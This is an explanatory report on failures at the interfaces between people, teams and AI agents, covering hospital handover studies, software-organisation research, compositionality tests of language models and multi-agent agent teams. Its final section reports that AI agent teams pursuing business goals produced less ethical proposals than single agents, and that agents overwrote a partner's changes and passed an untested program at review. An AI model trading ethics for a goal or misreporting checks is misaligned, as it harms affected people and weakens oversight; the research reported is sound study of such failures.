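Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Two hospitals had started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, and without them the overall fall would have been 13 percent instead of 23. Leaving them out understates the programme's effect, since they had the most room to improve, but a hospital with an average error rate should probably expect a smaller benefit.

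The training covered general teamwork as well as handovers, so it may also have prevented some errors within a shift. Even with these doubts, the study is stronger evidence than the software fault counts that working on the interfaces between people or teams reduces harm, because nobody in the software projects changed how teams dealt with one another and then measured the result.

### Later uses of I-PASS

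Many hospitals have since adopted I-PASS. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites research that found lasting improvements in safety and communication in various settings, but says it is less clear how well the programme lasts among more experienced doctors. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* names keeping up compliance as its most evident limitation. In a 2016 study it cites, a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors.

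Later studies show improvements in handovers more clearly than in patients' health. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit in a Sudanese teaching hospital, found significant improvements in every element of the handover. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70 percent of the staff who answered a survey thought that communication and safety had improved. Yet a comparison of 1,012 patients before the change with 972 after it showed no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. Those outcomes have many causes besides handovers and, unlike Starmer and colleagues, the researchers did not count medical errors, so the two results can both be right.

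### Malpractice claims

In a 2022 study, Kate Humphrey and colleagues looked for the causes of alleged harm in 498 malpractice claims. According to Business Wire's *Journal of Patient Safety Study Shows I-PASS Can Significantly Decrease Likelihood*, they found a communication failure in almost half. Of those, 40 percent involved a handover, or about a fifth of all claims. The researchers judged that a handover tool could have averted 77 percent of these handover failures, or about 15 percent of all claims.

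CRICO's *Structured Patient Handoff* reports that the most common lapses at handover were failures to pass on how ill the patient was and what to do if things went wrong. The I-PASS handover method includes a step for each of these.

CRICO's *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022) reports that malpractice claims with a communication failure cost an average of $237,600, compared with $154,100 for other claims, and were less likely to be dropped, denied or dismissed. Communication failures may do more harm than other errors, or they may just be easier to prove, since a record can show that one doctor knew something the next did not.

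Humphrey argues in *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* that better handovers would probably help more than the study suggests, because few cases of harm lead to a claim. The number of patients harmed at handovers must be larger than the number of claims, but the share of harm that involves a handover could be higher or lower than the fifth found among claims, because patients who sue are not a random sample. One of Humphrey's co-authors, Christopher Landrigan, also worked on the original I-PASS study and co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, so he had an interest in the finding that handover tools could prevent claims.

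### Conway's claim about organisations and designs

Two doctors at a change of shift know that one depends on the other, but people in a large engineering project may not know whose work depends on theirs. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, claimed that organisations can only produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". He argued that the designers of two connected parts must have agreed on an interface, while the designers of unconnected parts have nothing to agree on. When each part has its own team, the links between parts will therefore match the lines of communication between teams.

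One of Conway's examples was a research firm that assigned five people to write a compiler for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis. The name "Conway's law" comes from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, as Colyer notes in *The Morning Paper*.

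Connected parts are commonly designed by people who never discussed the connection, which Conway's argument, taken literally, rules out. The engineers who dropped the Mars Climate Orbiter's daily turn, for example, did not tell the navigators, whose calculations depended on it. Conway conceded in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. Later researchers have tested a consequence that matters more for quality: a product should have more faults if the people behind two connected parts do not communicate.

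### Organisation and failures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) in Microsoft's Windows Vista, with more than 50 million lines of code. They used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each binary, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those engineers had left the company, how many times it had been edited, and how far down the hierarchy there was a single manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits.

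A statistical model based on two thirds of the binaries then predicted which of the rest would be failure-prone in the first six months after release. The table compares it with models based on more traditional measures. Precision is the percentage of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the percentage of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Measures in the model | Precision | Recall |
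|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code, including its length | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Dependencies on other binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The most likely confounder is activity. A binary that needs a lot of work will attract more edits, engineers and departments, and it may fail more often because it is difficult or changes a lot. The number of edits is one of the eight organisational measures, and it is also used in the code-change model, whose recall came closest to that of the organisational model. Length alone is a less likely explanation, because the complexity model included it and still missed a third of the failure-prone binaries. Nagappan and colleagues do not report a model that combines the organisational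 and code-change measures, so we can't tell whether equally active binaries would differ in failures depending on whether they had a clear owner.

These results also concern faults within components rather than between them, since the interfaces between people who edit the same binary lie inside one component. An average of 31 engineers, or 465 possible pairs, worked on each binary that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows. Only two of the 31 had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, so the engineers had to learn most of what they needed to know about it from somebody else or from the code.

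### Developers who needed to coordinate

*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) measured more directly whether the right people were in contact. It covered two projects, a data-storage system with 114 developers in eight teams and in-vehicle software with 380 developers in 37 teams.

Two developers needed to coordinate, on this measure, if they had changed files that earlier pieces of work had tended to change together. Cataldo and Herbsleb multiplied a table of who changed which files (*A*) by a table of which files changed together (*D*), and then by the first table turned on its side:

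*C* = *A* × *D* × *A*ᵀ

Each cell of *C* shows how far one developer's work depended on another's. The match between needs and practice is the number of pairs who needed to coordinate and did, divided by the number who needed to. If ten pairs needed to coordinate and four did, the match is 0.4. In both projects, a pair could count as having coordinated merely because they belonged to the same team or worked at the same site. For the storage system, the researchers could also see who had discussed a piece of work in chat or in the system for tracking changes.

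A better match was associated with fewer faulty files. In the storage system, moving from the lowest same-team match (0.16) to the highest (0.42) lowered the estimated probability that a file had a defect after release by 18.6 percent. In the vehicle software, moving from 0.01 to 0.89 lowered the estimated probability of a defect by 7.6 percent, but this counted defects found in integration and system testing. These estimates control for file size, amount of change and number of dependencies. One technical measure, how tightly a file's neighbours were linked to one another, was associated with much larger reductions of 72 and 90 percent over its observed range.

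The difficulty of the work could explain much of the result. A change that crosses teams has a low same-team match by definition, and it is often harder than a change within one team, however well people communicate. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because the developers who contributed most took on more of the cross-team work, and their skill may have prevented some of the faults that poor coordination would otherwise have caused.

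The chat records come closer to measuring communication, and a better match in them was also associated with fewer faulty files. But the main contributors were better than their colleagues at using chat to reach the right people, so their skill may partly explain this result.

The people who needed to coordinate kept changing. In an average month, a developer on the storage system needed to coordinate with about 27 others, 3 of them new, and a developer on the vehicle software with about 26, 5 of them new. The same-team match fell over time in both projects. A division into teams that suits the work at the start can therefore become a poor fit even if nobody reorganises, and one would expect this to cause faults like the change-coordination faults at AT&T.

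### Coordination gaps in car design

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, looked for the same problem in car design. They used a large carmaker's engineering change orders, which record each step in designing a part, to map which subsystems were connected and which engineers had dealt with one another. A subsystem had a "coordination deficit" if its connections to other subsystems exceeded the communication between the engineers responsible. They then compared these deficits with warranty repairs.

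The study first covered cars from the 2005 model year. A repeat of the analysis for 2006 had 3,159 observations. In the repeat, subsystems averaged 4.54 warranty incidents on the study's scale. An increase of one standard deviation in the deficit was associated with 0.17 more incidents, or about 4 percent of that average. An increase from the smallest deficit to the largest was associated with 0.71 more, or about 16 percent.

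The most obvious confounder is how central a subsystem is in the car's network of connections. More central subsystems tended to have larger deficits (a correlation of 0.52), and they may also be harder to design. Gokpinar and colleagues tested centrality in a separate model but left it out of the one that estimated the deficit's effect. They did control for the previous year's warranty incidents, which should remove some of the lasting differences in difficulty. But if deficits also persist from year to year, this control will hide part of their effect.

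In an interview with Reliable Plant, Hopp said that inadequate communication accounted for roughly 20 percent of design problems. Managers in the industry had told him that design caused about 40 percent of all quality problems, which would make poor communication responsible for about 8 percent of the total. The 2006 figures similarly suggest that removing the average deficit would prevent about 6 percent of warranty incidents. Both estimates assume that poor communication causes the problems, since the analysis compares subsystems statistically and does not trace individual repairs to missing communication.

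Moderately central subsystems had the most warranty problems. Hopp suggests that they get overlooked because everybody expects the complex subsystems to be difficult and pays attention to them, while the simple ones need little coordination. The carmaker responded with an online organisation chart that helps engineers find the right person to talk to. Hopp hoped to measure the chart's effect, which would test the idea more directly, as the I-PASS study did for handovers.

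## AI models that solve the parts and fail the whole

Errors can also arise between the parts when a single solver does all the work. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the "compositionality gap", a measure of how often a language model gets a question wrong despite answering every part of it correctly. A model might know that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and that his birthplace lies on the Avon, yet fail to say which river runs through the birthplace of *Hamlet*'s author.

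A model that can solve each part of a problem but fails the whole may not have seen which parts it needed, may have made a mistake on one of them, or may have had all the results and combined them badly. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations on math problems with a test called OracleLadder.

### A test that supplies the plan and the answers

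A stronger teacher model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, used each problem's reference solution to write a fixed roadmap of sub-problems with answers. The tested model tried each sub-problem separately eight times. It then tried the whole problem eight times each with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap and the correct answers to the sub-problems. One success in eight attempts counted as solving a problem or sub-problem. A program compared the answers with the reference answers, so the grades did not depend on another model's judgement.

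A model that succeeds once it has the roadmap probably lacked a plan, while one that also needs the answers probably had trouble carrying out a step. Wang and colleagues use "composition gap" only for problems where the model solves every sub-problem alone but still fails the whole with all this help, which is the "strict gap" in the table. The "wide gap" also includes problems that the model failed unaided but solved with help.

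| Model | Solved whole unaided | Wide gap | Strict gap | Strict gap as share of unaided failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21% | 67% | 48% | 62% |
| Same model, trained on final answers | 30% | 59% | 44% | 63% |
| Same model, also trained on sub-problems | 27% | 64% | 47% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 65% | 48% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 47% | 33% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40% | 44% | 35% | 59% |

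The strict gap was the largest of five failure categories for all six models, accounting for 33 to 48 percent of the 354 problems. With the help, the models solved only 20 to 28 percent of the problems in the wide gap.

The roadmap helped, and its content mattered. The model trained on sub-problems solved 96 problems unaided and 123 with the right roadmap. It solved 78 with a roadmap for a different problem and 96 with general advice on breaking problems down. Adding the correct answers to the right roadmap raised the number to 140. The model still solved 119 when the right roadmap came with wrong answers, so the plan itself was useful.

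### What the strict gap contains

Some of the apparent failures were grading errors, such as a correct answer in a form the grading program could not read. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the problems in the strict gap, and it attributed 22 to 29 percent of them, depending on the model, to grading or formatting. Without these, the strict gap covers 24 to 37 percent of all problems.

Two of the researchers also examined 100 problems that the model trained on sub-problems had failed whichever kind of help it got. In 50 of them, the roadmap left out a step needed to get from the sub-problems to the final answer. Another 26 had a faulty or ambiguous reference answer. Only 18 were genuine failures to combine the parts. Five were beyond the model's ability, and one had a sub-problem that made no sense by itself.

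The most common error was therefore in how the teacher split the problems into parts. If the 100 problems are representative, this model genuinely failed to combine the parts on about 34 of the 354 problems, or roughly 10 percent instead of 47.

The true figure could be considerably higher. The two researchers initially agreed on only 67 of the 100 problems, and their rule for settling disagreements favoured other explanations over a failure to combine. When the teacher rewrote 45 of the incomplete roadmaps, the model still failed 28 of those problems, so a missing step may not have been the only obstacle. Wang and colleagues attribute 74 of the 100 to composition in their most pessimistic count.

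It could also be lower, because some of the 18 genuine failures were bad luck. When the model tried them again, it solved 11, six of them without help. A later check found faulty reference answers in five of the 18.

At least one failure seems clear-cut. Qwen3-8B, a relative of the audited model, solved both sub-problems of one problem in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still failed the whole problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts, so the problem was solvable from the information provided.

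### How the researchers chose and scored the parts

Wang and colleagues selected the 354 problems by keeping only those where Qwen3-8B-Base failed the whole problem in all eight attempts but solved each sub-problem at least once. This favours problems with easy parts and a difficult whole, so the percentages do not measure how often models solve the parts but fail the whole in math problems generally.

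A further test used problems selected only because Qwen3-8B had failed the whole. None of the 35 problems from the MATH500 collection fell into the strict gap, and one of the 38 from the AIME, an American math competition, did. On almost all of these problems, the model also failed at least one sub-problem.

Each roadmap in the further test had about five sub-problems instead of two, and the model had to solve all of them to pass. The size of the gap depends heavily on how finely the work is divided. For 39 of the original problems, Wang and colleagues had a second teacher write new roadmaps, which averaged 7.0 sub-problems instead of 2.2. Twelve of these problems were in gpt-oss-20b's strict gap under the original roadmaps, but none of the 12 remained there under the new ones, because the model failed at least one sub-problem in each.

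Counting one success in eight as a solution also inflates the wide gap. Suppose a model solves each of two sub-problems on 20 percent of attempts and always combines the results correctly. It has a 69 percent chance of solving each sub-problem at least once in eight attempts. But it gets both parts right in the same attempt only 4 percent of the time, so it has a 72 percent chance of failing the whole in all eight attempts. About half of such problems would count toward the wide gap even though the model combines results perfectly. The strict gap avoids this because the model receives the correct answers to the sub-problems.

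The strict gap has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues never tested the final joining step as a separate problem, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole. A model that fails even when given every earlier result may find the last step too hard. Treating that failure as an interface fault would be like finding the first four chapters of the swimming-pool report correct and blaming the interfaces for a bad recommendation, when the fault is in the unchecked fifth chapter, whose author can't write a good one.

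A small trial with programming problems had no strict gap. Qwen3-8B passed 6 percent of attempts unaided, 41 percent with a plan, and 89 percent with a plan and working helper functions. With the helper functions, it solved all 10 problems at least once. Wang and colleagues had accepted a plan only if the teacher's program, built from these functions, passed the problem's tests. This check ruled out the missing steps that were common in the math roadmaps, but it also left only 10 of 31 problems, possibly the easiest ones to divide.

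### Contracts between functions

Programs offer another way to test whether parts fit together. In the programming language Dafny, programmers can write a function's contract into the code. A verifier then tries to prove that the function keeps its contract and that every call to the function meets the contract's requirements. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, DafnyComp, from 300 verified programs. Each program has two to five functions in a chain, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers removed the contracts and asked 13 models to restore them.

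The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, restored contracts that passed verification for 7 percent of the programs in eight attempts. Ten of the 13 models scored 1 percent or less. In a later version of the paper with 400 programs, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a best result of only 2 percent on the chained programs.

One failure involved a function, digitSum, whose result can never be negative. The model left this guarantee out of the contract. The next function required a non-negative input, and the verifier could not prove that it would get one. Both functions were correct, but the contract between them was incomplete. Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures into four groups:

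| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts too weak, too strong or inconsistent for the functions that depend on them | 39% | The missing guarantee in digitSum |
| Code and proof contradict each other | 22% | An assertion that 0 is at least 1 |
| Broken step-by-step reasoning | 14% | A claim about a loop that stops being true as the loop runs |
| Other, including syntax errors and timeouts | 25% | |

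Only the first group consists mainly of interface faults. The second and third can easily occur inside a single function.

Xu and colleagues did not test the same functions individually, although the title suggests that models succeeded on them singly and failed on them together. They compare their results with success rates of 58 and 68 percent on two other benchmarks of mostly isolated functions. The functions in DafnyComp came from the more complicated part of a collection of programming exercises, so they may have been harder even in isolation. An average program has 3.2 functions. If a model had a 44 percent chance of getting each contract right, independently of the others, it would get them all right about 7 percent of the time, even if combining them added no difficulty.

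The results are also weak evidence about models that can use feedback. Claude 4 Sonnet restored the contracts of just 3 percent of the programs, although it had written all the originals. Xu and colleagues had it translate 1,200 programs from Python into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of revision to fix errors the verifier reported. It succeeded on 47 percent, and the benchmark programs come from those successes. The verifier acted as an integration check, showing the model where its contracts did not fit.

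### Probabilities that don't add up

Answers can conflict even if each is reasonable on its own. One forecaster might give the Republican a 60 percent chance of winning an election, and another might give the Democrat 60 percent. Either could be right, but together they add up to 120 percent. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures such conflicts by the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. If exactly one of *m* outcomes must happen, the distance is usually

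|*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₘ* − 1| / √*m*

In the election example, the distance is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. In one of Kotawala's cases, four models each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. Their estimates added up to 250 percent, which gives a distance of 0.75.

Kotawala's main experiment simulated a divided task by assigning related questions at random to four mid-tier models. Each model's own forecasts had first been made consistent, so any conflict came from combining answers from different models. The combined forecasts were inconsistent in 94 percent of cases where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, and in 66 percent of cases involving an event and its opposite.

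Part of the inconsistency came from disagreement between the models, so Kotawala repeated the experiment with four separate runs of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Between 22 and 60 percent of the inconsistency remained, depending on how the questions were related. It also persisted when the model always gave its most likely answer, so random variation between runs does not explain it.

Showing the models more of the whole question made their forecasts more consistent. On 100 questions with several possible outcomes, the fullest prompt reduced the average distance from 0.235 to 0.081, although 99 percent of the combined forecasts were still at least slightly inconsistent. A simple calculation can eliminate the inconsistency, usually by subtracting an equal share of the excess from each probability. But someone has to specify which answers must fit together, and the resulting forecasts can still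 be wrong.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Most of the models in these tests are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what the best can do. Comparisons between weaker and stronger models are more informative.

On the OracleLadder problems, the strict gap was 33 and 35 percent for the two strongest models and 44 to 48 percent for the other four. But the stronger models also failed fewer problems overall. As a share of unaided failures, the strict gap was about the same for all six, at 57 to 65 percent. The flaws in the test may partly explain this, since a wrong reference answer or an incomplete roadmap can make a strong model fail as well as a weak one.

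Size alone made little difference. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the same strict gap as Qwen3-8B-Base, with 8 billion. The model with the smallest gap was gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters and was trained to reason. In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao et al. (2025) likewise found that a prover with 671 billion parameters did worse on composed inequalities than on the simpler ones they were built from. All the provers they tested did poorly on the composed problems, even when given proofs of the parts.

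Models have improved quickly at verifying isolated pieces of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single-model score on DafnyBench, one of the two benchmarks Xu and colleagues used for comparison, rose from about 68 to about 89 percent. DafnyBench mainly tests whether models can fill in missing proof hints, so the improvement doesn't show whether they have become better at writing contracts that fit together.

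Kotawala repeated the forecasting experiment with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The share of inconsistent forecasts rose slightly, from 94 percent with the mid-tier models to 97.8 percent, but the average distance fell by 39 percent, from 0.118 to 0.072. Distance is the better measure because even a tiny discrepancy makes a forecast count as inconsistent. For a question with four outcomes, these distances correspond to probabilities that add up to about 24 and 14 points away from 100 percent. The test again mixed answers from four models, and GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode, so the results do not show how consistent one of these models would be alone.

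When a frontier reasoning model was responsible for the whole question and could delegate parts to other models before submitting a combined forecast, none of its 200 forecasts was inconsistent. This took about 6.7 model calls per outcome, compared with one when each model answered only its own part.

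## Failures in teams of AI agents

A single model working alone can look back at most of what it has written. Agents in a team see mainly what the others pass on, so they depend on handovers much as doctors do at a change of shift. Developers accept this because several agents can work in parallel and check one another's work. To find out what goes wrong, some researchers have labelled records of teams at work, and others have given the same tasks to teams and to single agents.

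### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is based on 1,642 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks for running teams of agents. In ChatDev, for example, agents play the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester of a software company. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as a music player. The teams failed on 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, but the tasks differed between frameworks, so the rates can't be used to rank the frameworks.

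Six experts read about 150 of the traces without a preset list of categories and noted whatever went wrong. The researchers condensed the notes into a list of 14 types of failure, which they call MAST. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in three rounds, revising the definitions after each round. By the end they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement was lower, at 0.79, on two frameworks that had played no part in developing the definitions.

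OpenAI's o1 labelled most of the collection without human help. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77 percent of the failures the experts had marked. About one in six of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

Cemri and colleagues group the 14 types into three categories. System design accounts for 44 percent of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32 percent and verification for 24 percent. In an early version of the paper, the shares were about 42, 37 and 21 percent. The shares also depend on the framework. On the same programming tasks and with the same model, MetaGPT, another simulated software company, had at least 60 percent fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

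### Which types lie between agents

These categories do not match the distinction between component and interface faults. For example, the most common type under misalignment between agents, with 13.2 percent of all labels, is a mismatch between what an agent concludes and what it then does. An agent working alone can make that mistake. The table sorts the 14 types of failure by whether they require a second agent.

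| Group | Failure types, with their percentages of all labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly between agents | Not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting a conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent's input (1.9), stepping outside one's role (1.5), withholding information (0.9) | 13.3% |
| Doubtful | Not recognising that the task is finished (12.4), drifting off the task (7.4), stopping too early (6.2) | 26.0% |
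| Possible in a single agent | Repeating a step (15.7), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8), losing earlier conversation (2.8) | 43.5% |
| Failed checks | Wrong check (9.1), missing or incomplete check (8.2) | 17.3% |

The doubtful types are interface faults if, for instance, the agents disagree about who decides that the work is done. A failed check lets an existing fault through rather than introducing a new one. Without the failed checks, interface faults make up 16 to 47 percent of the labels, depending on how one counts the doubtful types. That range is too wide to tell whether teams of agents have more or fewer interface faults than the software projects did.

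In one clear interface fault in the collection, a supervisor repeatedly tried to log in to a phone app. The app's agent had information about the required username format but did not share it, the supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reread traces labeled as misalignment to find cases where one agent clearly misjudged another's role, knowledge or intentions. They excluded 258 traces from teams that solved math problems, because the solver's partner in those teams was only a program that ran its code. Of 242 other traces, 39 (16 percent) contained such a case. In one, an agent for Spotify needed an access token, but the supervisor gave it account passwords instead.

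This count is probably too low, because Ishfaq and Melo also required each trace to yield a test question with a reasonably clear answer. The sample is also skewed toward MetaGPT, which produced 217 of the 242 traces. Of those 217, 86 came from CodeLlama, an older model whose traces often consisted of repeated prompts and circular exchanges.

The MAST collection includes no single agents working on the same tasks, so it cannot show how many of the failures came from dividing the work. Cemri and colleagues did test some changes to ChatDev with the same model. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 points. Adding an integration check, which compared the finished program with the overall aim of the task, raised it by 15.6 points. Without such a check, ChatDev's review had passed a chess program because it compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. The test set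 had only 30 programs, so 15.6 points is about five programs.

### Messages in the wrong format

Some teams fail because one part of the system cannot read another's output. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model, format errors caused 22 percent of failures on a set of science questions, 53 percent on a broader set of knowledge questions and 57 percent on math problems. The rest were wrong answers.

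Stronger models make fewer such errors. On the knowledge questions, AgentVerse did unusually badly with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, but not with the larger versions. In another framework, which used GPT-4.1 for general assistant tasks, tool use was the most common problem and caused 45 percent of the failures.

A grader can also mark a team's correct answer wrong because of its format. On the math problems, AgentVerse with Llama 3.3 70B scored 79 percent when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, and 26 percent under one set of fixed rules. When Huang and colleagues checked the graders against human judgement, the model-based graders agreed with it more than 98 percent of the time, and the best set of rules 65 percent. Some of the failures that older papers attribute to teams may therefore be grading errors.

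### Discussions that leave mistakes uncorrected

A team of agents can all answer the same question and then debate it, instead of dividing a task, so that the discussion acts as a kind of check. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. The agents ran on freely downloadable models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Language models built the list of error types and assigned the labels, which matched human annotators' labels well on a sample of 200 debates.

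The researchers also labelled 500 debates that ended in a right answer. The table shows the percentage of debates with each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching agreement, for example too early | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% |

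The large difference in recovery follows partly by definition, since agents that correct their mistakes tend to end up with the right answer. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, because they suggest that success depended less on whether an agent made a mistake than on how the group handled it.

Overall, debate helped more often than it hurt. It turned a wrong majority into a right answer in 21 percent of the debates and a right majority into a wrong answer in 4 percent. But about two thirds of the wrong majorities stayed wrong. On ethical questions, debate changed 12 percent of the answers from right to wrong and only 3 percent from wrong to right.

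In debates between agents, better evidence reduced failures far more than extra agents did. On questions that require combining several facts, the failure rate was 75 percent when agents relied on what they knew and 36 percent when they could look things up. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly change overall failures. All the agents in a debate work on the same question, so these results are weak evidence about faults between separately built parts.

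### Teams compared with single agents

Kim and colleagues gave the same tasks to single agents and to four kinds of team. In the first kind, members worked in isolation and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, members debated. In the fourth, members had a coordinator and could also contact each other directly. They tested 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Every configuration had the same total text budget, so each team member could do less than a single agent working alone.

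| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Relative change, worst team design | Relative change, best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The best result came from teams with a coordinator, which raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative increase of 80.8 percent. The worst came from teams of isolated agents in Minecraft, which had a success rate of 17.0 percent compared with 56.8 percent for a single agent, a relative fall of 70.0 percent. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

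The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. Three agents can separately research the regulatory news, the company filings and the operations behind a merger. To make an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that did the crafting was needed. This is a decomposition fault because the team would waste much of its budget even if every agent did its part correctly. The loss might have been smaller with a larger budget.

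Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. But this pattern comes from only six sets of tasks, and it was no longer statistically clear when Kim and colleagues accounted for that small number.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's most quoted numbers are that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These numbers cannot be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

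The study defines two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates, *E*(team)/*E*(single), where *E* is one minus the success rate. The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause, based on the text in the traces. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. The task-level ratios in this table are calculated from the average success rates.

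| Design | Success rate | Trace-level amplification | Task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Isolated agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues report a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than these averages imply. Either way, isolated agents failed moderately more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent did.

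The trace-level figure for isolated agents is also puzzling. These agents have the highest amplification, yet they never communicate, and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them. In the study's statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

Their breakdown of errors by type is more useful. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages, was 1.8 percent with a coordinator, 3.2 percent with debate and 12.4 percent in teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact. The rate of failures to use information established earlier was about 8 percent with a coordinator, compared with a baseline of 16 to 25 percent. On these figures, a coordinator prevented more errors than the extra communication caused.

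### Two agents in one codebase

On software repairs, Kim and colleagues' teams did at most 15 percent worse than a single agent, but each team worked on one repair at a time. *CooperBench* (2026) tests a harder division of work, in which two coding agents each build a different feature of the same program. The features are logically compatible, but the agents have to change overlapping or interdependent code. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

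The features are the same in both conditions, so the lower success rate is good evidence that dividing the work does harm. The MAST traces cannot provide this evidence. Agents misjudged what their partner planned to do and what their partner had seen. They duplicated work despite warnings and overwrote changes they believed would merge cleanly. Developers at AT&T had similar trouble with changes to parallel releases.

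The benchmark includes conflicts by design, so the 25 percent is not an estimate for ordinary projects, where a sensible manager would try to give closely linked features to the same agent. Some pairs of agents found ways to coordinate that often led to success, and the researchers hope to train agents by rewarding such coordination.

### Constraints that nobody passed on

Dividing a task can also remove a constraint that a single agent would have respected. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams, mainly using Claude Opus 4.1. Each task had a business goal that conflicted with ethics.

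In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had penalised a company, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. A language model graded the proposals against the published principles that Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, uses to train Claude. In the other two tasks, a software team built either a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers measured ethics directly in these two, for example by the share of recommended articles that contained misinformation.

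On average, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, their ethics scores were 2.9 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.3 points without the refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's scores for the same proposals were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85.

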